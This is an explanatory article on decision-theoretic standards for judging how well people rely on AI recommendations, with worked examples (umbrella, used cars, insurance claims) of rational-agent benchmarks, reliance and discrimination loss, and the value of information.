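# Decision-theoretic benchmarks for how much people should rely on AI recommendations

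## What it means to rely well on an AI recommendation

A decision-theoretic benchmark for reliance on AI is a standard for judging how well people use AI recommendations. It compares what a person did with what a rational agent would have done with the same information, payoffs and costs of checking. The person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation, as when a doctor consults a diagnostic model or a judge reads a computed risk score. Reliance here means following the recommendation in that decision. Most experiments on such decisions have used a simpler standard, under which people rely well if they follow the AI when it is right and reject its recommendation when it is wrong.

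Suppose a used-car buyer thinks an advertised price is too high, but an AI that has processed the same photographs and specifications calls it reasonable. The buyer has to decide before finding out which judgment is wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gave 240 people a task of this kind. Each participant judged 16 German listings as reasonable or overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had settled the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers picked listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them. Participants' average accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, depending on how much of the AI's reasoning they saw, so copying the AI every time would have beaten the average participant in every version of the experiment. The kind of mistake they made is less obvious, because it depends on the standard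 used to judge their reliance.

### The parts of a decision

Jessica Hullman (2023), a computer scientist at Northwestern University, complained in a blog post that research on "AI-advised decisions" rarely defines a decision. She takes her definition from statistical decision theory. A person chooses from a set of possible responses, and how good each response is depends on the state, a fact that is uncertain when the person chooses. A scoring rule, or payoff, assigns a value to each response in each state. A signal is anything the person sees that carries information about the state, and an AI's recommendation is one signal among others.

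*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these parts with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. The state is rain or no rain, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | −100 |
| Take the umbrella | −50 | 0 |

Let p be the probability of rain. The expected payoff of a choice is its payoff in each state, weighted by the probability of that state. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected payoff of −100p, and taking it has an expected payoff of −50(1 − p). Taking it is better when

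−50(1 − p) > −100p, which simplifies to p > 50/(50 + 100) = 1/3.

So a rational person takes the umbrella once the chance of rain passes one third, even if rain is still less likely than not. The same algebra works for any choice between two actions that can each go wrong in one way. A person should act when the probability that action is needed exceeds the loss from acting needlessly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to act when needed.

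The probability of rain depends on what the person has seen. Their prior is the probability before any signal. Suppose it rains on 20% of days. That is below one third, so the person leaves the umbrella at home, with an expected payoff of −20. Now suppose they can look at the sky first, and clouds appear on 80% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. Then 16% of days are rainy and cloudy and 24% are dry and cloudy, so 40% of days are cloudy. The probability of rain given clouds is 16/40, or 40%. This is the posterior, the probability after the signal. It is above the threshold, so the person should take the umbrella on cloudy days. On clear days the posterior is about 7%, so they should leave it at home. This policy raises the expected payoff from −20 to −16.

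Under this policy, the person also carries an umbrella they don't need on the 60% of cloudy days when it doesn't rain, but they are still right to take it.

With AI advice, the state is the correct answer, and the signals include the person's own judgment, the details of the case and the AI's recommendation. If the question has two possible answers and the person disagrees with the AI, exactly one of them is right. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best choice is to follow the AI if the probability that it is right, given all the signals the person sees, is greater than one half.

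That rule can be set against what the used-car participants did. Across all versions of the experiment they overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials, and the advice they overrode was wrong about 32% of the time. The advice they followed was wrong about 22% of the time. So they had some sense of which advice to doubt, but on average nowhere near enough to justify overriding it. (Some individual overrides may have cleared one half. The average can't rule that out.)

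### The outcome-based standard

The usual definition of appropriate reliance is an outcome-based standard that does not use decision theory. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) give its strictest form, which is that to complement an AI, a person must adhere to its recommendations "if and only if these recommendations are correct". Under this standard, following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, says that overreliance is typically defined as accepting incorrect output.

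Researchers quantify the definition in slightly different ways. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Over-reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when the AI was wrong, and under-reliance is how often they did not switch when it was right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped and that the AI misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had first got right. It gives the optimal rate for both errors as 0%, but notes that reaching it would require well-calibrated AI systems and discerning users.

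The standard is still dominant. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers and found that ten used the plain version, which scores every final decision against the correctness of the advice. Oddly, if a person and an AI independently reach the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, this version counts the case as over-reliance, even though the advice changed nothing. Another ten papers used a refinement that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which drops the cases where the person and the AI initially agreed. It measures how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one, and how often people who started with a right answer kept it despite wrong advice. This is an improvement, but researchers still have to sort the cases by who turned out to be right.

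### Judging by hindsight

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that nobody can apply the outcome-based standard at the moment of choice. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. They also describe two loan applications with identical details, on which an AI gives the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-based standard, the loan officer should have followed the AI in one case and rejected its recommendation in the other, even though the applications were identical.

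Long before AI advice, psychologists knew that outcomes sway how people judge decisions. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician performed a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but which kills 8% of patients. Students gave the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the odds in both versions and had been told to rate the thinking rather than the result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, also found that outcomes affected how people rated the decisions.

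Baron and Hershey still give outcomes a legitimate role. People can learn about probabilities from the results of many similar decisions, and when an observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. A person therefore needs an AI's track record to form a posterior about its next recommendation, but that posterior can't include the outcome of the next case.

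The problem with the outcome-based standard is clearest when the AI is right more often than the person in every kind of case the person can recognise from the case details, the AI's answer, their own answer and how sure they feel. Always following the AI is then the best available policy, yet the standard counts each of the AI's mistakes as over-reliance by the person. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Someone unsure of an answer should clearly take the AI's, but in about one case in 100,000 the standard would classify doing so as over-reliance.

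Their proposed replacement, "strategy-graded" reliance, asks whether the person followed whichever party they should have expected to do better.

The older, outcome-based standard of accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones is reasonable when an answer is easy to check once somebody has produced it. If an AI asserts that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall, so the signal all but reveals the state. The decision-theoretic standard reduces to the outcome-based one when people can learn the truth before deciding, without effort or expense. They can't do that for used-car prices, loan defaults or most medical decisions.

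### Too much reliance and too little

Judging reliance in hindsight adds noise, and it can also confuse relying too little with relying too much. An earlier paper, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), points to a contradiction in the literature. Many experiments find that people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the AI more. Yet when researchers sort the mistakes by outcome, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, so they seem to have followed it too much.

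Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A person who can't tell its good advice from bad follows it on 950 of them and overrides it on the other 50, at random. On average, they will accept 855 right answers and 95 wrong ones, and override 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, for a total of 860 correct decisions and 140 errors. Because 95 of the errors count as over-reliance and only 45 as under-reliance, a researcher might advise the person to be more sceptical. But if they followed the AI on only 900 questions, still at random, they would average 820 correct decisions. If they always followed it, they would make 900 correct decisions, and all 100 errors would count as over-reliance.

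The used-car experiment has a similar difficulty. The table compares participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict with those who also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, each with an explanation. The first four rows are percentages of all trials.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 50.8 | 58.0 |
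| Overrode right advice | 24.2 | 17.0 |
| Followed wrong advice | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Overrode wrong advice | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| Correct decisions | 61.8 | 66.9 |

Under-reliance is the bigger problem in the first column when errors are counted, at 24.2 against 14.1 for over-reliance. The order reverses when the errors are expressed as rates, as they are in many studies, because participants accepted 56% of the wrong advice and rejected only 32% of the right advice. The two measures differ because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the rates divide by groups of different sizes. In the second column, the over-reliance rate is higher still, at about 65%, but the decisions are better. A designer whose only aim was to reduce over-reliance would therefore pick the display that produced more mistakes. Mishra and colleagues found a clear rise in adherence to right advice, but could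 not distinguish the change in responses to wrong advice from chance. They conclude that the richer displays made people agree with the AI more, without helping them tell when it was wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues had warned that a display or explanation may improve decisions merely by getting people to follow the AI more often.

The overall rate at which people follow recommendations is also, by itself, a weak measure of how well they rely on an AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Their decisions are all correct if they override exactly the wrong recommendations, but only a third are correct if they override only right ones.

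### What another standard has to fix

A better benchmark than hindsight has to specify what information the person had, how much each outcome was worth to them, and what they would have had to give up to learn more.

Information matters because people can only be expected to act on differences they could have seen. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail on snow. An experienced photographer overrides it there, but it would be strange to call a beginner irrational for relying on it if they had never heard of the problem. In the used-car study, participants got no feedback on their answers, so they could not learn from results how good the AI was. Comparing them with an agent who knows the 75% figure therefore partly measures what they could not have known.

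The threshold depends on the payoffs. Suppose buying an overpriced car costs the buyer €2,000 and walking away from a fair one costs €500. By the umbrella rule, the buyer should walk away whenever the chance that the car is overpriced exceeds 500/2,500, or 20%. If the buyer's only information comes from an AI that is right three times in four, a verdict of "reasonable" leaves a 25% chance that the car is overpriced. The buyer should therefore walk away, even though the advice is probably correct. Payoffs also determine how much a mistake matters. Guo and colleagues note that a yes-or-no measure treats choosing a slightly less reliable party and choosing a far less reliable one as the same error. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) found such a gap between errors and losses in simulated agents. On hard tasks, overreliance was more common with a poor AI than with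 a good one (0.280 against 0.119), yet regret, which measures the loss from errors, was lower (0.167 against 0.441).

Effort is the easiest of the three to forget. The car buyer could make fewer mistakes by looking up comparable listings or paying a mechanic, but whether that is sensible depends on how much time and money the checking takes. Raees and Papangelis observe that people are less likely to over-rely when a mistake would harm them, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are labelling the sentiment of a tweet. Participants in the used-car study received £2.50 however well they did, so one who skimmed the listing and went with a hunch may have judged the car poorly but still used their time sensibly.

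Researchers can use several kinds of evidence to study how far people fall short of a standard that takes all this into account. Formal models derive the best use of advice from stated assumptions, though they can't show that anyone behaves that way. Reanalyses of published experiments measure how far participants fall short of a rational agent, but are limited to the data the original researchers recorded. New experiments can test the effects of changing rewards, effort or information, usually with small stakes. Records from courts, clinics and offices cover decisions with real stakes, but the true state is often unknown. For example, if a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back for trial.

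## Comparing a person with a rational agent who has the same information

Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework for measuring reliance compares a person with a hypothetical rational agent instead of evaluating them in hindsight. The agent sees the details of the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. It picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff, and its average score is the standard for judging the person.

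The idea comes from research on charts. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) imagine someone who reads a weather forecast and decides whether to salt a car park. Salting on a night that stays above freezing loses 10 points, and failing to salt on a freezing night loses 100. The expected low is always 5 °C, but the uncertainty around it varies, which changes the chance of frost. By the same reasoning as in the umbrella example, a chart that shows the uncertainty is worth 2.27 points a night, because a rational agent can then salt only on the riskier nights. A chart that shows only the expected temperature is worth nothing, because it looks the same every night.

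### Choosing between two answers

To apply this to AI advice, Guo and colleagues separate three roles. A human recommender gives an answer without help, an AI recommender gives its own, and a decision-maker sees both and submits one. In most experiments the same person is both the human recommender and the decision-maker. If the original task is to say whether an insurance claim is fraudulent, for example, the derived task is to choose whose answer to submit.

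Let y be the correct answer, h the person's own answer, a the AI's answer and f the final answer. The payoff is S(f, y), so choosing the person's answer gives S(h, y) and choosing the AI's gives S(a, y). The signal v consists of h, a and the case details x.

The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's:

γ = Pr(f = a | a ≠ h).

Cases where the person and the AI agree drop out, as they do in the measure that Schemmer and colleagues introduced.

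The rational baseline is the expected payoff of the better fixed policy. An agent limited to it knows how well each party does overall but doesn't look at individual cases:

R∅ = max{ E[S(h, y)], E[S(a, y)] }.

The rational benchmark is the expected payoff of an agent who looks at each case and picks the party with the better prospects there:

R = E[ max{ E[S(h, y) | v], E[S(a, y) | v] } ].

The difference between them is the value of rational complementation,

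Δ = R − R∅.

Δ is the most that choosing between the two parties case by case can add to the performance of the better one alone. If the agent expects the same party to do better in every kind of case it can recognise, Δ is zero.

The appropriate reliance level is the share of disagreements that the rational agent resolves in the AI's favour. A person over-relies if their share is higher and under-relies if it is lower. This measure quantifies Fok and Weld's strategy-graded reliance.

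### A worked example

Suppose an insurance assessor and an AI disagree about 100 claims. Each claim is either valid or fraudulent, so either the assessor or the AI is right about each one. Every correct decision earns one point. The case details show which of three types a claim belongs to.

| Type of claim | Disagreements | AI right | Assessor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 40 | 36 (90%) | 4 |
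| Complicated | 30 | 18 (60%) | 12 |
| Unusual | 30 | 6 (20%) | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Always following the AI gives 60 correct decisions and always following the assessor gives 40, so the baseline is 60. The rational agent follows the AI on routine and complicated claims and the assessor on unusual ones. Its reliance level is 70%, and it gets 36 + 18 + 24 = 78 decisions right. The value of rational complementation is 78 − 60 = 18.

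The agent still makes 22 mistakes. For example, it accepts four wrong AI answers on routine claims because the signal doesn't distinguish them from the 36 right ones.

(Claims on which the assessor and the AI agree don't affect the comparison. If they agreed on another 200 and were right on 170, every total would rise by 170 and every difference would stay the same.)

Now suppose the assessor follows the AI on 80% of the claims of each type. They accept 48 of its 60 right answers and reject 8 of its 40 wrong ones, for 56 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues call this average payoff the behavioural performance,

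B = E[S(f, y)].

At 56, it is 22 below the benchmark and 4 below what the assessor would have scored by copying the AI every time.

### Two sources of loss

The assessor's reliance level is 80% and the agent's is 70%, so by this definition the assessor over-relies. To find out how much of the shortfall this explains, Guo and colleagues introduce a second rational agent, who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person does but may choose in which cases. Its expected payoff, the mis-reliant rational benchmark, is

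Rᵐ(γ) = max E[S(c(v), y)], subject to Pr(c(v) = a | a ≠ h) = γ,

where the maximum is over all rules c that pick either h or a for each signal. The best rule ranks the disagreements by the AI's expected advantage over the person and follows the AI from the top of the list until it reaches the required share. At 80%, that means all the routine and complicated claims and 10 of the unusual ones. The agent gets 36 + 18 right on the first two types. On the unusual claims it gets 2 right by following the AI and 16 by following the assessor, for a total of 72.

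The gap between the person and the benchmark then splits into two parts, both in units of Δ:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ(γ)) / Δ = (78 − 72) / 18 = 6/18

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ(γ) − B) / Δ = (72 − 56) / 18 = 16/18

The assessor loses a little by following the AI too often and much more by following it in the wrong cases. The two losses add up to 22/18, which is greater than one because the assessor did worse than the baseline. Someone who beat both the AI alone and the person alone (complementary performance) would have losses that add up to less than one.

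Guo and colleagues point out that discrimination loss can have two causes. The assessor may not realise that the AI is bad at unusual claims, or may not realise that they themselves are good at them, and the formula can't separate these causes.

The split also doesn't predict what would happen if somebody tried to reduce one of the losses. Suppose a manager tells the assessor to cut their reliance to the ideal 70%, and they do so evenly across all three types. They get 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 right. Reliance loss disappears, but discrimination loss rises to 24/18 and the decisions get worse. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. Reliance loss is what a perfect discriminator would gain by changing how often they follow the AI, but a person who can't discriminate may gain nothing from the same change.

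The framework differs from outcome-based measures mainly in setting a lower ceiling on accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues also separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Their measure of quality places a person's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, between the worst and best results arithmetically possible at that person's rate of adherence. Under this measure, the highest attainable result for these 100 claims is 100 correct decisions, reached by following the AI on exactly the 60 claims it gets right. The rational agent makes 78 correct decisions at 70% adherence and scores only 0.8. Schoeffer and colleagues would call its adherence over-reliance because 70% is more than the AI's 60% accuracy. Their measure is easier to use, since it needs only the AI's accuracy, the rate of adherence and the final accuracy, but like other outcome-based measures it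 scores people with hindsight.

### Why loss is measured in payoff

Guo and colleagues reject measuring reliance loss as the distance between the person's reliance level and the ideal one, because a person can be far from the nominal ideal and lose nothing. In the extreme case where neither the person's answer nor the AI's carries any information about the truth, following the AI never, always or half the time gives the same expected payoff.

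The insurance example shows the same problem in a milder form. A perfect discriminator who follows the AI on only 40% of disagreements is 30 percentage points below the ideal. They follow it only on routine claims and get 72 right, a loss of 6. Someone who follows it on 100% of disagreements is 30 points above the ideal and gets 60 right, a loss of 18. The second loss is three times as large because the AI is only slightly better than the assessor on complicated claims and far worse on unusual ones. If the AI were right on 51% of complicated claims instead of 60%, ignoring it there would lose less than one correct decision.

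The ideal reliance level also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as the car buyer's threshold did. Suppose that missing a fraud is three times as bad as wrongly flagging a valid claim, and that whenever the AI and the assessor disagree about a complicated claim, the AI classifies it as valid and the assessor classifies it as fraudulent. The chance of fraud in these cases is 40%, which is above the threshold of 1/4 for flagging a claim. The rational agent therefore sides with the assessor on complicated claims, and the ideal reliance level falls from 70% to 40% even though the AI is as accurate as before.

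Dividing by Δ makes it possible to compare different tasks, but it can exaggerate losses when Δ is small. Suppose the AI were right on 49% of unusual claims instead of 20%. The baseline would be 68.7, the benchmark 69.3 and Δ 0.6. The assessor who follows the AI on 80% of every type would get about 61 right instead of 56, yet their losses would total about 13.5 instead of 1.2. When Δ is zero, the losses are undefined. The raw difference in payoff is therefore useful alongside the ratio.

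### Why explanations can't help this agent

Many AI systems explain their recommendations, for example by highlighting the words that most influenced them. Guo and colleagues included the explanation in the agent's signal in the 2024 conference version of their paper. They removed it in a later revision, arguing that an explanation is a "garbling" of the case details and the AI's answer, meaning that someone could produce it from those two things without knowing anything more about the state.

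Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove the claim for any explanation z that a system computes from the case details x and the AI's answer a. An agent who has x and a could work out z without help, so it can do anything that an agent with the explanation can do. An agent who has all three can ignore z. Neither can do better than the other, so

R(x, a, z) = R(x, a).

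The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. Under this theorem, a garbled signal is not worth more than the original in any decision problem.

The same reasoning applies to the AI's answer, a. If the agent has all the model's inputs and can give any answer, it could have worked out a itself, so R(x, a) = R(x). An AI recommendation is therefore valuable to a rational agent that can give any answer only if the AI had inputs that the agent lacks.

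People can still benefit from AI advice, because this result assumes an agent who extracts everything a case contains, instantly and without effort. In the maze example from Fok and Weld, the picture of the maze already contains the way out, so a highlighted path adds nothing to the agent's information, but it spares a person a long search. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes a similar point about encrypted messages. In classical information theory, an enemy's encrypted messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, even if nobody can read them. If information instead means what an observer with limited computing power can use, then decrypting a message creates information.

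Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two kinds of imperfect agent that an explanation could help. One sees only a blurred version of the case, and benefits if reading the explanation takes less effort than extracting the same facts from the case details. The other has accurate beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action, because it lacks time or computing power. It might judge how likely the AI is to be right by checking whether the features in the explanation are the ones it would expect to matter. An agent who doesn't know how case details, AI answers and outcomes are related can't benefit in either way, and would need an explanation that gives direct information about the truth, such as the probability that the AI is correct.

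Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree, arguing that an explanation can also help by directing people to information in the case that they would otherwise have missed, even if it proves nothing by itself. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because both sides are describing people for whom thinking takes effort. It does imply that if this kind of explanation improves someone's decisions, they weren't making full use of the case before. The theorem doesn't cover explanations that contain new facts. If an AI quotes a document the person has never seen, the quotation is an additional signal that even the rational agent could gain from.

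### The person's answer without the AI

To calculate any of these quantities, a researcher needs to know h, the answer the person would have given alone. Without h, the researcher can't tell whether someone whose final answer matches the AI's followed the AI or had thought the same all along. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, make this criticism of studies that treat agreement with an AI as reliance on it.

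The conference version of the framework assumes that people answer each question before seeing the AI's recommendation. The revision assumes only that they have some inner model with which they could answer it, but that answer, h, still appears in the formulas, so researchers need a way to obtain it. They could ask for it first, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions people never form a separate judgment before the AI is involved, and that those who do may become anchored to their first guess. They point to an alternative by Tejeda and colleagues, who in 2022 used a cognitive model to infer people's reliance strategies without asking for an initial answer, and then tested its predictions in image classification experiments. This avoids anchoring, but the result then depends on how accurate the cognitive model is.

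This comparison is even harder to make for conversations with a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the user's and the model's contributions become hard to separate over many turns, that an output may be partly right, and that questions about careers or relationships may have no correct answer. They give the example of a user who accepts a chatbot's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation. A reliance level based only on final answers would count this as no reliance.

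### One answer or a blend

The agent may only choose between two existing answers, which is a serious restriction when the answers are numbers. Suppose rain is as likely as not, and a person and an AI each see a separate clue that points the right way 70% of the time, with independent errors. When both clues point to rain, each of them puts the chance at 70%. Somebody who combined the clues would put it at

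0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%.

If the person and the AI both put the chance of rain at 70%, the agent in the 2024 framework can submit only 70%. A farmer who should bring in the harvest whenever the chance of rain exceeds 80% would then leave it in the field. The case also wouldn't count towards the reliance level, because the two forecasts are the same.

A similar problem arises in yes-or-no tasks because the framework's agent must accept any answer on which the person and the AI agree. Suppose a doctor and an AI both classify a lump as benign, but 10% of lumps like it are cancerous. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the doctor should order a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The 10% risk therefore justifies a biopsy, but the framework's agent has to accept the benign classification.

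Guo and colleagues describe the benchmark as an upper limit on what any participant can be expected to score. That holds only if participants always submit one of the two answers. A person who can average the two, or reject both, could beat it. Guo and colleagues list continuous answers among their limitations, and they lift the restriction in their later work on complementary information, where the rational agent may take any available decision after seeing all the signals. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise defines the value of an AI's signal by the best possible use of it. In that framework, the joint value of the AI's and the person's signals is usually what matters for assistance, rather than the value of the AI's signal alone.

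### Knowing what the signals mean

The rational agent has the same signals as the person, but it also knows how often each combination of signals and states occurs. In the insurance example, it knows that the AI is right on 90% of disputed routine claims and 20% of disputed unusual ones, which a real assessor may never have learned.

If the assessor knows only that the AI is right in 60% of their disagreements, their best strategy is to follow it every time, which gives 60 correct decisions. The mis-reliant benchmark at a reliance level of 100% is also 60, so their reliance loss is 18/18 and their discrimination loss is zero. The framework therefore classifies the whole shortfall as over-reliance, even though the assessor made the best possible use of what they knew.

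Wu and colleagues write that their framework is useful whether or not people behave like rational agents. This is a fair defence of using the benchmark as an upper limit on what anyone could gain from the signals in an experiment, which shows whether using the advice well could have made a difference. It doesn't justify criticising participants who, like those in the used-car study, got no feedback on how good the AI was.

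A person may also know things that the agent doesn't, such as what a doctor has learned from talking to a patient that isn't in the record. Some of this information reaches the agent through the doctor's own answer, but a plain "yes" looks the same whether the doctor was certain or guessing. A doctor who overrides the AI only when certain could therefore exceed the agent's expected payoff, which is supposed to be the upper limit. To test for private knowledge, Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest checking whether the agent's expected payoff rises when it sees people's unaided decisions as well as the model's inputs. The test can detect only the knowledge that shows up in those decisions.

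## Telling missing information apart from badly used information

The test for private knowledge measures how much one piece of information is worth to someone who already has another. The same kind of measurement can help explain why a person with AI advice falls short of the rational benchmark. They may lack information that would have improved their decision, or they may have it and use it badly.

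### What a signal is worth

Let R(V) be the expected payoff of a rational agent who sees the signal V and may then take any available decision. Let R(∅) be its expected payoff when it knows only the prior. The value of information is the difference,

v(V) = R(V) − R(∅).

In the umbrella example, looking at the sky raised the expected payoff from −20 to −16, so that signal is worth 4 points. A signal's value can't be negative, because a rational agent can always ignore the signal.

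If a person already has information H, the AI's signal A is worth only what it adds. Its marginal value is

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

Suppose an app reports only whether the sky is cloudy. The app is worth 4 points to someone in a windowless office and nothing to someone who has just come in from outside, even if it is always right. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a similar medical example, in which an AI reads the same X-ray as an expert. The AI may be valuable to a non-expert, but it gives the expert almost no new information.

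The marginal value can also be much higher than the value of the AI's signal alone. The same paper describes a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, and they draw on separate evidence. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, because healthy patients are far more common. After two flags it is 83.1%. Suppose treating a healthy patient is as bad as leaving a sick one untreated, so treatment makes sense only when the chance of disease is above 50%. One flag is not enough to justify treatment, so each is worth nothing alone. But among a million patients, treating those with both flags would reach 490 sick people and about 100 healthy ones, a net gain of 390.

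Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, work out when one source makes another less valuable. They prove that this can happen only if the first source could change the decision by itself. The doctor's flag can't, so it can't reduce the value of the AI's. (The pair is worth at least as much as the AI's signal alone, so if v(H) is zero, v(A | H) is at least v(A).)

When both sources can change the decision, seeing one can make the other more or less valuable. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the sources settled different questions, and seeing the first made the second 2.25 times as valuable. With different starting beliefs, the same sources settled the same question. Each was worth 2.5 points alone, but once a person had seen one, the other was worth only about 0.09 points.

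### What a person's decisions already contain

Researchers rarely know everything a person knows, but they can record the person's decisions. In their later work, Guo and colleagues use the decisions D as a stand-in for the person's information. They define the agent-complementary information value of a signal V as

ACIV(V; D) = R(D, V) − R(D).

R(D) is the expected payoff of a rational agent who sees only the person's decisions, knows how they relate to the state, and may choose differently from the person. ACIV is how much this agent would gain from also seeing V. Here are the values for four people who could look at the clouds before deciding whether to take an umbrella.

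| The person takes an umbrella | Their own payoff | R(D) | R(D, clouds) | ACIV of clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on cloudy days | −16 | −16 | −16 | 0 |
| Never | −20 | −20 | −16 | 4 |
| Always | −40 | −20 | −16 | 4 |
| Only on clear days | −44 | −16 | −16 | 0 |

The person who takes an umbrella only on clear days has the lowest payoff, but the ACIV of clouds is zero because their decisions reveal the clouds perfectly. An observer could reverse each decision and get the best possible payoff. All 28 points this person loses come from using information badly. The person who always takes an umbrella loses 20 points by choosing the wrong fixed policy and another 4 because their decisions don't vary with the clouds.

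A high ACIV doesn't show why the information is absent from someone's decisions. A person who never takes an umbrella may have no window, or may see the clouds and ignore them. Because a yes-or-no decision doesn't record how sure the person was, ACIV can also overstate how much the signal could add to what they know.

If D is instead the AI's output and V is the person's judgment, ACIV measures what the person could add to the AI.

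To estimate ACIV from past cases, Guo and colleagues train one model to predict the state from the person's decisions, and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal. For each case, they find the best decision under each prediction and calculate its payoff in the actual state. The estimate is the average increase in payoff from adding the signal. They recommend testing the models on cases held out of training (cross-validation), because a flexible model can otherwise memorise the data and make a signal look more valuable than it is.

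The predictions also need to be well calibrated, so that events with a predicted probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Guo and colleagues prove that better decisions could change the estimate by at most twice the average calibration error, multiplied by the range of possible payoffs. That can still be a large change. In their X-ray data, three standard prediction methods gave values of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the same images, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

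ACIV is an average over all cases. The version for a single case, instance-level agent-complementary information value (ILIV), covers only cases where the signal takes a particular value v:

ILIV(v; D) = E[payoff using v and D | V = v] − E[payoff using D alone | V = v].

For the person who never takes an umbrella, learning that it is cloudy raises the expected payoff on cloudy days from −40 to −30, so the ILIV of a cloudy observation is 10. Learning that it is clear does not change the expected payoff, so the ILIV of a clear observation is 0. Since 40% of days are cloudy, the average ILIV is 4, the same as the ACIV.

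Guo and colleagues also allow for a false signal. For example, an agent who hears "cloudy" on a clear day takes an umbrella and scores 40 points less on average than if they had left it at home. The researchers use such comparisons to choose which features of a case an explanation should highlight, and they tested this idea in a house-price experiment with 421 people.

### Signals that are better for every payoff

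The value of a signal usually depends on the payoffs. But one signal is "Blackwell more informative" than another if it is worth at least as much whatever the payoffs and the prior. By Blackwell's theorem, this is true exactly when the second signal is a garbling of the first. For example, a thermometer reading is Blackwell more informative than a copy made by a clerk who sometimes writes down the wrong number.

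Most pairs of signals have no such ranking. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) gives an example in which half the patients have Covid and half have flu. A cough affects 90% of the Covid patients and 50% of the flu patients, while a fever affects 50% and 90%, respectively. A Covid drug gains 30 points for each Covid patient who takes it and loses 20 for each flu patient. Giving it to everyone with a cough earns an average of 8.5 points per patient in the whole group, while giving it to everyone without a fever earns 6.5. For a flu drug with the payoffs reversed, fever is the better guide by the same margin, so neither symptom is Blackwell more informative than the other.

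This ranking is useful when people disagree about payoffs, or when payoffs vary between patients. Guo and colleagues note that doctors may weigh a missed diagnosis differently for a younger patient than for an older one. If the state has only two possible values, researchers need to test only simple payoffs, each with one threshold probability at which the best action changes, because every other payoff is equivalent to a combination of these. A signal that is at least as valuable as another at every threshold is therefore at least as valuable for every payoff.

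An AI that is more informative on its own may still help a decision-maker less. Suppose a doctor could use one of two AIs, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, whichever answer is correct. The first is more informative in Blackwell's sense. But if it just repeats the doctor's own reading while the second draws on separate evidence, only the second can improve the doctor's decisions. Guo and colleagues therefore also compare the ACIV of different AIs at every threshold.

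### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also do worse with an AI than without one. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease and then tests positive. A positive result is four times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one (a likelihood ratio of 4), so the odds of disease rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and the probability from 50% to 80%.

Now an AI reads the same test result and also puts the probability at 80%. If the doctor treats this as a second, independent test, they multiply the odds by 4 again and get 16:1, or 94%. The right answer is still 80%, because there has been only one test. This mistake is called correlation neglect.

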